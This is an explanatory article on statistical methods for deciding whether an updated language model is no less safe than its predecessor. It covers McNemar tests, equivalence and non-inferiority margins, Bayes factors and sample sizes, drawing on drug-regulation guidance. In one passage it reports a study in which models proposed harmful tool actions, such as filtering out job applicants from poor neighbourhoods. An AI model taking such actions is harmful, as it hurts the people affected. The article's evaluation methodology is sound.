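# Bayes factors and equivalence tests for deciding whether an updated AI model is as safe as its predecessor

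## What must be shown before an updated model is called no less safe

Developers often update large language models with new training data, more safety training or a cheaper way of running the same network, and any of these changes can alter how the model responds to a dangerous request. Before release, developers commonly run the old and new versions on a safety benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts with a rule for marking each answer safe or unsafe, and compare the counts. Both counts are subject to chance error, because a different set of similar prompts would have given somewhat different counts. The developer must therefore decide how good the comparison has to be before calling the new version no less safe. Drug regulators have long faced the same decision about new medicines, and they use equivalence and non-inferiority tests to make it. The main alternative is the Bayes factor,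 which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

Suppose a developer puts 2,000 harmful requests to both versions. The *incumbent*, the version now in use, gives 40 unsafe answers, an unsafe rate of 2.0%. The *candidate*, the updated version that may replace it, gives 48, or 2.4%. Both versions faced the same prompts, so the developer can sort the prompts by what each version did:

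| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent safe | 1,932 | 28 | 1,960 |
| Incumbent unsafe | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,952 | 48 | 2,000 |

On these prompts the candidate did worse by 0.4 percentage points. That is only an estimate of δ, the candidate's true unsafe rate minus the incumbent's, in percentage points, over an unlimited supply of such prompts. The release decision should rest on δ, which is positive when the candidate is worse.

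### An ordinary test finds no difference

The usual first step is a significance test. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the analyst adopts provisionally and then tries to discredit with the data. Here the assumption is that δ is exactly zero. On 1,952 of the prompts the two versions behaved alike, and those prompts cannot show which version is worse. The evidence lies in the other 48, the *discordant pairs*, which one version answered safely and the other unsafely. If δ were zero, each of these would be as likely to go against one version as against the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, measures how far the split strays from even:

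z = (28 − 20) / √(28 + 20) ≈ 1.15

If δ were zero, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 25% of the time, so the *p-value* is 0.25. An exact calculation gives 0.31, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version needlessly cautious and recommended a small correction, which brings the figure back to 0.25. This is far above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

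The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, here that the two versions are equally safe, so it cannot also give the probability that they are. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, warns against reading the p-value as that probability.

A *confidence interval* is more informative. It is a range of values for δ that are reasonably compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to +1.08 points. It includes zero, which is consistent with the test, but it also includes a rise of one full point, which would mean 30 unsafe answers per thousand harmful requests instead of the incumbent's 20.

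### Absence of evidence

Now keep the rates as they are and change only the size of the benchmark.

| Prompts | Unsafe from incumbent only | Unsafe from candidate only | p-value | 95% interval for δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 7 | 0.56 | −0.96 to +1.76 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 28 | 0.25 | −0.28 to +1.08 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 280 | 0.0003 | +0.19 to +0.61 |

The smallest benchmark has the highest p-value, which looks reassuring, but its interval includes a near doubling of the unsafe rate. Only the largest benchmark rules out a rise of one percentage point, even though its p-value is low enough to look alarming. If "no significant difference" were the condition for release, a developer could meet it by testing less.

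*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two release rules for a single model update. In its example, the candidate's true benchmark score is 0.20 below the incumbent's, the developer tolerates a drop of 0.05, and the measured change has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 0.10. Under the rule "release unless the data show harm", this candidate is released with probability 0.558. Under the rule "release only if the data rule out a drop beyond the tolerance", the probability is 0.00083. Doubling the standard error raises these probabilities to about 0.81 and 0.008. Under the second rule, however, the probability of releasing a candidate whose true drop is beyond the tolerance can never exceed 5%, however imprecise the measurement. The paper's release simulations show the same pattern.

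Researchers with statistical training often make this mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding, and estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles took it to mean that there was no effect. In medicine, a review of 88 studies that claimed two treatments were equivalent found that 67% of them based the claim on a non-significant test (quoted in van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019, *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*).

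A stricter analysis can change the verdict considerably. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a project that had repeated published cancer biology experiments. The original studies had treated 15 effects as absent, and the project counted 11 of these findings as successfully replicated because both the original and the repeat were non-significant. Only 4 passed when Pawel and colleagues required both studies to rule out all but small effects, even with a generous definition of "small". Most of the rest were inconclusive.

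### Which mistake the 5% guards against

A *type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a *type II error* is failing to reject a false one. When the null hypothesis is "δ is zero", a type I error is a false alarm that leads the developer to hold back a candidate that is as safe as the incumbent. A type II error is a missed regression, which exposes users to a less safe model.

The familiar 5% threshold limits only how often the test raises a false alarm. How often it misses a regression depends on the size of the regression and the number of prompts. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, an international guideline that Japan's medicines regulator PMDA publishes, describes the usual limits in medicine as at most 5% for type I errors and 10% to 20% for type II errors. Those limits are sensible when a type I error would put a useless drug on the market. But in a release test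 whose null hypothesis is "no difference", the more dangerous mistake is missing a regression, which is a type II error and so falls under the looser limit.

The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis. The analyst assumes that the candidate is worse by an unacceptable amount and clears it only if the data refute that assumption. A type I error is then a *false clearance*, in which a candidate passes although its regression is too large to accept. This is the error that matters, and the test's significance level now caps its probability. Having too few prompts now keeps the incumbent in service, because the data cannot refute the assumption.

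### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Before seeing the data, the developer has to set a *margin*, m, which is the smallest regression that counts as too large to accept. The margin must be greater than zero because no finite benchmark can show that two rates are identical. Once it is set, the developer can test two claims that "no difference detected" does not support. *Equivalence* is the claim that δ lies between −m and +m. *Non-inferiority* is the claim that δ is below +m, with no limit on how much better the candidate may be.

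Either claim can hold or fail whether or not the ordinary test gives a significant result. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with heart rates, treating differences of up to three beats per minute as irrelevant. In two small groups, the difference is non-significant (p = 0.28), but the data do not establish equivalence either, so the result is inconclusive. In a second comparison, with many more measurements, the difference is also non-significant, but there is firm evidence of equivalence. In a third, the difference is statistically significant but the groups are still equivalent, because the data are precise enough to detect an effect too small to matter. With a one-point margin, the 20,000-prompt row above would be a similar case, because the candidate is almost certainly worse, but by a tolerable amount.

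To justify releasing an updated model on safety grounds, a developer should establish that it is non-inferior to the old one, since an improvement in safety is no reason to keep the old model. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a close counterpart, non-inferior safety, which means that the new treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. The margin for unsafe answers is above zero, unlike in trials of how well a drug works, where it is below zero because a higher score is better. The idea also appears in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains a rule on similarly safe models.

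The two-sided claim matters when a large change in either direction would be bad. Bioequivalence trials, which compare two formulations of the same medicine, are the standard example, because too much or too little of the drug in the blood is a problem. For a language model, the worry is excessive refusal, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly on a test of 2,000 harmful ones. If the candidate had given 4 unsafe answers instead of 48, it would easily pass a non-inferiority test. The drop might reflect better judgement, or the model might now also refuse to help a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose. This candidate would fail an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point, which would prompt someone to investigate.

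A two-sided equivalence test is a crude alarm for excessive refusal, because real improvement would also set it off. If the updated model is meant to be safer, a separate count of refusals on harmless requests is a better check. The two-sided test is more natural when the update should have changed nothing, such as when the candidate is a compressed copy of the incumbent for cheaper hardware. Even a welcome change is then a sign that the copy is not faithful.

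Reversing the null hypothesis deals with random noise, but it does not help if the evaluation cannot detect differences between models. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect such differences between treatments *assay sensitivity*. A trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of falsely finding equivalence or non-inferiority. A safety benchmark would have the same problem if its prompts were so blunt that any version of the model would refuse them. Such prompts pull the estimate of δ towards zero while leaving the confidence interval narrow.

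### Evidence for a negligible difference

A p-value can be evidence against a null hypothesis but not for it, however large the p-value is. A *Bayes factor* can be evidence for or against the null hypothesis, because it compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data.

The 48 discordant prompts give a small example of a Bayes factor. Under the first hypothesis, the versions are equally safe, and each discordant prompt goes against the candidate with probability one half. Under the second, that probability is two thirds, which here corresponds to a δ of about 0.8 points. The chance of the observed split, 28 against 20, is 5.9% under the first hypothesis and 5.6% under the second. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these chances, about 1.06. Pawel and colleagues note that a value close to one means the data favour neither hypothesis. The test "found no difference", but its data are almost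 as likely under a regression of 0.8 points as under equal safety.

To get from a Bayes factor to a belief, the analyst needs a starting point. The *prior* is how probable a hypothesis was before the data came in, and the *posterior* is how probable it is afterwards. *Odds* express such probabilities as a ratio, so that 80% against 20% is odds of 4 to 1. Linde and van Ravenzwaaij (2023), in *baymedr*, a guide to software for such analyses, give the rule that connects them:

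posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If these are the only two hypotheses, a developer who starts at even odds on equal safety ends at 1.06 to 1, a probability of 51%. One who starts at 4 to 1, or 80%, ends at about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. Nearly all of that 81% comes from the odds the developer held before running the benchmark.

Unlike McNemar's test, the Bayes factor distinguishes evidence of equal safety from weak data. If the 48 discordant prompts had split 24 to 24, the Bayes factor in favour of equal safety would have been about 17, compared with about 2 if there had been only 12 discordant prompts, split 6 to 6. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases.

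A release decision concerns ranges of δ, not the two exact values used above to keep the arithmetic short. Patra and Jha point out that a Bayes factor in favour of a difference of exactly zero does not by itself show that the difference is negligible. The hypothesis to test is therefore that δ lies in the *null region*, the range from −m to +m where differences are small enough to ignore. The *Bayes factor for equivalence* is the probability of the data if δ is inside the null region divided by their probability if δ is outside it. To compute it, the analyst must state beforehand how plausible each value of δ is within each of these two ranges, and different assumptions give different Bayes factors. A significance test does not require these assumptions, and much of the argument between the two approaches is about whether requiring them is a strength or a weakness.

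### A trap in the word "null"

"Null" has opposite meanings in equivalence testing and Bayesian analysis. The equivalence test from drug regulation consists of *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one against differences of −m or less and one against differences of +m or more. Its null hypothesis, which Linde and van Ravenzwaaij call the "null hypothesis of non-equivalence", is that the versions differ by the margin m or more. In Bayesian analysis, the null region is where the versions hardly differ.

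Both senses of "null hypothesis" can appear within a few pages. In the 2019 paper by van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, the null hypotheses of the equivalence design lie outside the margins, and a little later the null hypothesis of the interval Bayes factor lies between them. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, define the equivalence test's null hypothesis as a difference of at least m in either direction, and compare that test with a Bayesian method whose name includes the words "interval null". A developer therefore hopes to reject the null with the TOST but to find evidence for it with the Bayes factor. If a release note reads only "the null hypothesis was rejected", readers can't tell whether the candidate passed or failed.

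## Choosing how large a regression may be ignored

The margin defines the hypotheses in both the non-inferiority test and the Bayes factor for equivalence, so changing it can change either result. On the 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval for δ ended at +1.08 points, so the developer can rule out a regression of 2 points but not one of half a point. The Bayes factor shifts in the same way, because an observed rise of 0.4 points would be very surprising if the true rise were above 2 points but quite ordinary if it were 0.6.

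### Why the data cannot supply the margin

Deciding how large a regression is acceptable requires a judgement about what people could do with the additional unsafe answers and about the benefits of the update. A benchmark can only show how large the regression is likely to be. Several statistical shortcuts still require this judgement, although they seem to avoid it.

One shortcut is to use a conventional threshold. Statisticians often measure the gap between two percentages with Cohen's h, and a common rule of thumb calls an h of 0.2 "small". If the unsafe rate starts at 2%, an h of 0.2 means a rise to 5.7%, so nearly tripling the number of unsafe answers counts as a small effect under this convention.

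A developer can also set the threshold from the benchmark's own noise, by running the incumbent twice and treating any difference no larger than the gap between the two scores as negligible. This rewards bad measurement, because a noisier benchmark lets the developer ignore a larger regression.

A developer might also be tempted to pick whatever margin the available prompts can test, because the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. A margin ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many prompts. The European Medicines Agency says in its draft guideline that defining "an arbitrary achievable margin" is not good practice. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, the sponsor should admit that it cannot demonstrate the claim to the expected standard.

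### Why the margin comes first

The limit on false clearances holds only if the developer chose the margin before seeing the results. Suppose the announced margin and the candidate's true regression are both exactly 1 point. A test at the 2.5% level, the usual one in non-inferiority trials, will clear this candidate about 2.5% of the time. If the developer widens the margin to 1.5 points whenever the test fails, the candidate will pass about 30% of the time, given a standard error of 0.35 points, as on the 2,000 prompts. A developer who keeps widening the margin until the test succeeds will clear every candidate.

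The European Medicines Agency "strongly" discourages sponsors from defining or changing a margin after seeing the data, because they can hardly prove that the data did not influence them. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) main guidance on non-inferiority trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), describes a typical case. A company's trial fails to show that its drug is better than an existing one, and the company then argues that the same data show the drug to be no worse. The FDA does not accept this argument if the company chose the margin after it knew the results.

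Bayes factors are open to the same abuse. An analyst who has seen the results can always choose a null region wide enough to cover the observed difference and its likely error, and the data will then appear to support the null hypothesis.

### How drug regulators derive a margin

Most non-inferiority trials exist because a placebo would be unethical. When an effective treatment for heart attacks is available, doctors cannot give some patients a dummy drug, so they compare the new drug with the established one. The regulator still wants to know whether the new drug works at all, and the margin makes an indirect answer possible:

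new drug's benefit over placebo = established drug's benefit over placebo − new drug's shortfall against the established drug

The FDA uses *M1* for the whole benefit of the established drug over placebo, as estimated from earlier trials. If the established drug's benefit is at least M1 and the new drug falls short of the established drug by less than M1, the new drug must be better than placebo. To be cautious, analysts usually set M1 at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from the earlier trials instead of at the best estimate.

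Ruling out a shortfall of M1 shows only that the new drug has some effect. Patients with a serious illness should not lose most of an effective treatment's benefit, so sponsors normally test against a smaller margin, *M2*. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss, and it can never exceed M1.

The FDA illustrates the steps with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The established drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in the pooled placebo-controlled trials. The lower end of the interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate, and the FDA approved the drug.

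Only the first of these numbers came from data. The decision to keep half was a judgement. The FDA acknowledges that half is a typical choice partly because keeping 60% or more would require impractically large trials. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version gave no new definition.

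The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It accepts that keeping a fraction of the established drug's effect helps to show that a new drug beats placebo, but not that the fraction is enough clinical justification by itself. If the established drug has a very large effect, losing half of it could be disastrous for patients. The agency wants sponsors to explain what the loss would mean clinically, citing earlier trials in the same field and advice from experts or patient representatives.

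The two regulators also disagree about whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not let sponsors widen the margin for assumed advantages when they plan a trial. Sponsors must first demonstrate the advantages, which then count in the overall assessment of benefits and risks. This disagreement matters for AI developers because a candidate is nearly always better than the incumbent at something, or there would be little reason to release it. The European approach suits them better because it separates the question of whether the candidate is less safe from whether its other qualities make up for that.

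### When the old effect no longer holds

M1 comes from past trials, so the argument works only if the established drug would still beat placebo by as much today. Regulators call this the *constancy assumption*, and researchers cannot test it unless the new trial has a placebo group. The FDA describes the uncertainty about it as largely unquantifiable. Its examples include ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now take other effective drugs too, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much benefit.

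Whether an effect is constant can also depend on the scale. In the streptokinase trials, the death rate among placebo patients was falling over time. Even if the drug kept preventing the same share of deaths, it would lower the death rate by fewer percentage points, and an M1 of 2.1 points would become too large. The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later drugs of this type. Tenecteplase was compared with alteplase, an established drug that reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk, so the largest tolerable ratio between the new drug's risk and the old drug's was 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

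Instead of setting a fixed margin, sponsors can use the *synthesis* method, which combines the historical and new trials in one calculation and fixes only the fraction of the benefit to keep. If SE_H and SE_N are the standard errors of the historical and new results, the synthesis method uses √(SE_H² + SE_N²), while the fixed-margin method in effect uses the larger sum SE_H + SE_N. The FDA regards the difference as an allowance for small departures from constancy. The European Medicines Agency points out that sponsors cannot justify a margin clinically under the synthesis method, because the method never states one on the scale of the outcome.

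### Margins for harm

This reasoning is about whether drugs work. The FDA states that its 2016 guidance does not give recommendations on using non-inferiority designs to evaluate safety. The European Medicines Agency includes "non-inferiority of risk profiles" in its draft, but says little about how large the margin should be. It advises sponsors to base the margin on a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk, and usually to compare the new drug with the best available treatment. M1 does not apply here, because a side effect is not a benefit that the new drug must partly preserve.

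Regulators have nevertheless set numerical limits on harm. In FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance for makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes, the agency addressed the concern that such drugs might cause heart attacks and strokes. It asked companies to compare the rate of these events on the new drug with the rate in a control group, and set limits for the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the two:

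| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Not enough for an application; a further large safety trial needed |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, but the company must generally run a further trial to show that the ratio is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Approval possible, generally with no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA added that meeting the 1.8 limit would not be reassuring if the best estimate of the ratio were 1.5. It also asked for an independent committee to classify the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and for trials to include high-risk patients, who would probably take the drug.

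These limits can be tried on the 2,000 prompts. The candidate's unsafe rate is 48 / 40 = 1.2 times the incumbent's. The interval for a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is the square root of the number of discordant pairs divided by the product of the two unsafe totals:

ln(1.2) ± 1.96 × √(48 / (40 × 48)) = 0.18 ± 0.31

Converted back, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.64. The candidate would fall in the middle band, where a company could sell its drug but the regulator would require another trial.

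The figures 1.8 and 1.3 were policy choices that the guidance does not derive, and the agency dropped them in 2020. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft replacement, explains that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events, and that some had found a reduced risk. Advisers wanted further trials after approval to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data instead of a uniform rule. The draft asks for a minimum amount of experience with each drug, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. A safety margin can therefore rest on a regulator's judgement about acceptable risk, and the regulator can revise it as evidence accumulates. Language models do not yet have a comparable record that would justify relaxing a limit.

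### What could play the part of M1

The closest AI counterpart to a placebo is a version of the model without its safety training. M1 would then be the difference in unsafe rates between that version and the incumbent. Suppose the version without safety training answers 60% of the 2,000 requests unsafely, compared with the incumbent's 2%. The difference is 58 points, and the lower end of its interval is about 56. Requiring a candidate to keep half of that effect would give a margin of 28 points, so a candidate that answered nearly 30% of harmful requests unsafely could pass. This is an extreme case of the European objection to fractions, and it means M1 can't be used to set the margin.

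M1 is still useful as an upper limit on M2. Suppose the requests are so mild, or so blatant, that even the untrained version answers only 3% of them unsafely, and the whole effect of safety training on this benchmark is 1 point. A margin of 1 point would accept a candidate that had lost all of that effect, and the rule that M2 must not exceed M1 would alert the developer to the problem.

This ceiling is also easier to measure for AI than for medicine. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-group trial of the new drug, the old drug and a placebo scientifically best but often hard to justify, because some patients go without effective treatment. A developer who has kept a copy of the model from before safety training can run it on the same prompts in a closed test without denying anyone treatment. This measures the gap directly, so the developer does not have to assume that an old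 figure still holds.

That assumption would be risky. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how often models propose harmful actions through software tools, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They tested each model with and without a system instruction to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. The share of responses with a harmful action, before any of the paper's other interventions, was:

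| Model | With the instruction | Without it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 69.5% | 15.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.9% | 20.6% | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.4% | 48.4% | 44.0 |

The same safeguard instruction added 2 points to Qwen's safety score and 44 to that of the large Llama model. If developers set the margin at half of the instruction's effect, Qwen could regress by about 1 point and the large Llama model by 22, so the model that depended most on the instruction would get the largest allowance. The effect can also change with how evaluators ask the questions. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

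### Points, ratios and weighted harm

This leaves the developer with the European criterion, an acceptable increase in risk. The developer can apply it most directly by counting unsafe answers. If the developer expects N harmful requests while the candidate is in service, and would accept at most A more unsafe answers than the incumbent would have given, the margin is A / N.

If the old model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely, a margin of 1 percentage point allows the new model's rate to rise to just under 3%. That is up to 50% more unsafe answers, or 10,000 more per million harmful requests. A developer who would accept only 1,000 more needs a margin of 0.1 points, which takes about a hundred times as many benchmark prompts. This calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble the harmful requests that users will send.

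A margin in percentage points allows the same number of additional unsafe answers whatever the incumbent's rate, while a ratio allows the same proportional rise. The two can differ greatly:

| Incumbent's unsafe rate | Limit with a 1-point margin | Limit with a ratio of 1.5 | Extra unsafe answers per million allowed by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.15% | 500 |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 10,000 |
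| 10% | 11% | 15% | 50,000 |

The 1-point margin is far too lenient when the old model is very safe, since it allows unsafe answers to become eleven times as common. The ratio limit allows more additional harm the worse the old model is, so it is too lenient for a poor one. A developer could require the new model to meet both limits, so that the ratio prevents a large relative increase in unsafe answers and the margin caps the absolute increase.

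Ratios are harder to estimate when unsafe answers are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 prompts would produce about two unsafe answers from the incumbent, and one more or fewer would change the ratio greatly. If the incumbent gave none, the ratio would be undefined. Even in the running example, the ratio test is harder to pass. At a base rate of exactly 2%, a ratio of 1.5 is the same as a 1-point margin. But the upper limit for the ratio is 1.64, a rise of about 1.3 points, while the upper limit for the difference is 1.08 points. The ratio's limit is higher because the incumbent's 2% is also an estimate.

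Both scales treat all unsafe answers as equally bad, so an insulting joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count once. A *harm-weighted* margin weights each answer by severity and limits the rise in the weighted total. Suppose one severe answer counts as much as 50 minor ones, and 2 of the incumbent's 40 unsafe answers are severe. Its total is 38 + 2 × 50 = 138. If 6 of the candidate's 48 unsafe answers are severe, its total is 42 + 6 × 50 = 342, about two and a half times the incumbent's. If none are severe, its total is 48, about a third of the incumbent's.

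This approach is weak because the weights are guesses and a few severe answers dominate the result. In the first case, the verdict depends on four prompts. Setting a separate margin for each level of severity avoids having to decide how many mild failures equal one severe failure. It also has a precedent in medicine, where the FDA generally expects a more stringent M2 when a treatment's failure leads to an irreversible outcome such as death. However, the severe category needs many prompts of its own, because its margin will be the tightest.

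### Margins in recent AI papers

AI researchers have started to use equivalence margins, and the sizes vary widely. Gringras set a margin of ±2 points in a study of whether safety scores change when developers wrap a model in software that plans, criticises or divides up its work. The study covered six models and four safety benchmarks. Gringras registered the margin publicly before collecting the data, which rules out the worst abuse, choosing a margin to fit the results.

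Whether 2 points is a small difference depends on the base rate of unsafe answers. When planning the sample size, Gringras assumed that models would give safe answers 90% of the time. A 2-point rise from a 10% unsafe rate means a fifth more unsafe answers, while the same rise from the incumbent's 2% would double them. The margin also applied to averages over all the models and benchmarks. For a single model on a single benchmark, 500 test cases gave a good chance of detecting only drops of about 5.8 points or more, so testing a 2-point margin there would have needed far more cases. A developer updating one model needs a margin for that model, because an average can stay within 2 points while individual models change much more, as some did in this study.

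Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used a margin of ±10 points in *NOLLI*, a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. They set the margin in advance and found that accuracy on directly translated puzzles was equivalent in the two languages, with differences between −2.7 and +5.0 points. When building the benchmark, they adjusted the puzzles until a reference model solved about 75% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, with a tolerance of 10 points either way. A language gap within the margin is therefore no larger than the imprecision they accepted in the difficulty levels. This makes the margin sensible for comparing puzzles, but it doesn't take harm into account. On a safety benchmark where the older model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, the same margin would allow that rate to rise to almost 12%.

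Bonás and colleagues used a 5-point tolerance for a different purpose. They altered models' internal activity to change how often the models took harmful actions. To avoid damaging ordinary tool use, they accepted an alteration only if accuracy on legitimate tasks fell by no more than 5 points. The check used 86 tasks, so 5 points was about four tasks. The rule applied to the observed drop, not to the upper end of an interval, so the true drop could easily have been larger. They note that passing the check does not establish non-inferiority. A developer who used such a 5-point "margin" for safety would repeat the mistake of treating a pass on a weak test as proof that the model is as safe as its predecessor.

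### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Because margins are hard to justify, a researcher might prefer to report the smallest margin the data support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. For non-inferiority, that margin is the upper end of the confidence interval, which is 1.08 points on the 2,000 prompts. For equivalence, it is the distance from zero to the farther end of the interval, which here is also 1.08 points.

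*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) defends this kind of reporting. Ferrara asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computations. Their answers scored 50.07% at distinguishing real alterations from sham ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ferrara reported that this was non-significant and also used an equivalence test to show that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points, which tells readers how large an ability the models could still have.

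Two effects can look nearly equal even when the data support a claim of equivalence only at a wide margin. Bonás and colleagues compared two ways of constructing their alterations and found that the effects differed by at most 1.8 points. The widest of their six intervals, adjusted for the number of comparisons, ran from −7.01 to +3.15 points, so a claim of equivalence across all six would need a margin above 7 points. They rightly say that these comparisons establish neither superiority nor equivalence, and they label their separate analysis of equivalence margins exploratory.

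For a single comparison, this kind of report is statistically sound. The statement "the regression is smaller than the upper limit" will be false in about 2.5% of repeated studies, whatever the true regression is, and nobody has to choose a margin. The European Medicines Agency warns that this error rate can fail to hold when a trial tests several outcomes under one plan, because drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to repeating the test with ever smaller margins. It therefore wants conclusions to be based on the margin fixed beforehand. Bayes factors offer no equivalent, because although an analyst can calculate one for each of a series of margins, the margin at which the evidence becomes strong also depends on the prior.

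The more serious problem for a release decision is that the upper limit does not establish how large a regression is acceptable. With the same unsafe rates, a benchmark of 500 prompts would support a margin of 1.76 points and one of 20,000 a margin of 0.61. A developer who tested less could still announce that the candidate was "non-inferior to within 1.76 points" without committing to withhold a model at any margin. Whoever approves the release must still decide whether 1.76 points is too much, and must now do so after seeing the result and under pressure to launch.

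It is better to fix the margin and confidence level beforehand and publish the upper limit next to the verdict. Readers who think the margin is too generous can then apply their own. If the developer in the example had committed to a margin of 1 point and a 95% interval, the upper limit of 1.08 would mean that the data did not rule out an unacceptable regression. Without that commitment, the developer could easily treat 1.08 as close enough to 1.

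## Collecting paired results, and enough of them

The upper limit of 1.08 points is the observed rise of 0.4 points plus 1.96 standard errors of 0.35 points each. The developer cannot control the rise, but can reduce the standard error by designing the comparison well and using enough prompts.

### Why both versions should answer the same prompts

Some harmful requests draw unsafe answers far more often than others. If each version of the model answered its own random set of 2,000 requests, one set would probably contain more of the requests that tend to draw unsafe answers, and the version that received it would look less safe than it is. Giving both versions the same requests removes this source of error.

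To calculate the standard error, give each prompt a score of +1 if only the candidate's answer was unsafe, −1 if only the incumbent's was, and 0 if the two versions behaved alike. The average score is the observed difference, 8 / 2,000 or 0.4 points. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since only discordant prompts have a non-zero score, the average of the squares is just the share of discordant prompts:

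variance = 48 / 2,000 − (8 / 2,000)² ≈ 0.0240

standard error = √(0.0240 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35 points

An analyst who treated the two sets of answers as independent would add the variances of the two unsafe rates instead:

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.024 × 0.976) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 points

The difference comes from the 20 prompts on which both versions failed. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on only about one of the 2,000 prompts, and about 86 prompts would have been discordant instead of 48. With separate sets of prompts, each version would need to answer about 3,600 to match the precision of the paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical. Pairing should work especially well for an update, because a retrained model usually fails on many of the same requests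 as its predecessor.

Developers can benefit from pairing only if they save the result for each prompt. The totals of 40 and 48 alone are compatible with 8 to 88 discordant prompts, and so with a standard error of 0.14 to 0.47 points.

### How many prompts a margin requires

*Power* is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it was designed to support when that conclusion is true. Here it is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For non-inferiority, the relevant distance is the gap between the true difference δ and the margin m, and the error rate is one-sided:

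n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / (m − δ)²

In this formula, d is the share of discordant prompts, z_α is 1.645 for a 5% false-clearance rate, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. If 2.4% of prompts are discordant and the versions are equally safe, a margin of 1 point requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.024 / 0.01² ≈ 1,500 prompts

A margin of 0.1 points requires about 150,000. At the stricter 2.5% level, the two figures are about 1,900 and 190,000.

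These figures assume that the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent, which may be optimistic. For a 1-point margin at the 5% level, the required number changes quickly with the true difference:

| True difference in points | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| −0.4 (candidate safer) | 760 |
| 0 | 1,500 |
| +0.4 | 4,100 |
| +0.8 | 37,000 |

A candidate with a true regression of 0.4 points is acceptable under this margin, but it would have only about a 53% chance of passing a test with 2,000 prompts. A developer who expects an update to reduce safety slightly should therefore plan a larger test. Adding prompts after a failure until the candidate passes is no substitute, because it gives the candidate extra chances to pass.

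The developer also has to guess the share of discordant prompts before running the candidate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. For an incumbent with a 2% unsafe rate, this gives 0.0196, not far from the 0.0240 in the example. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers were correct, so results from the developer's own previous updates are a safer guide where they exist.

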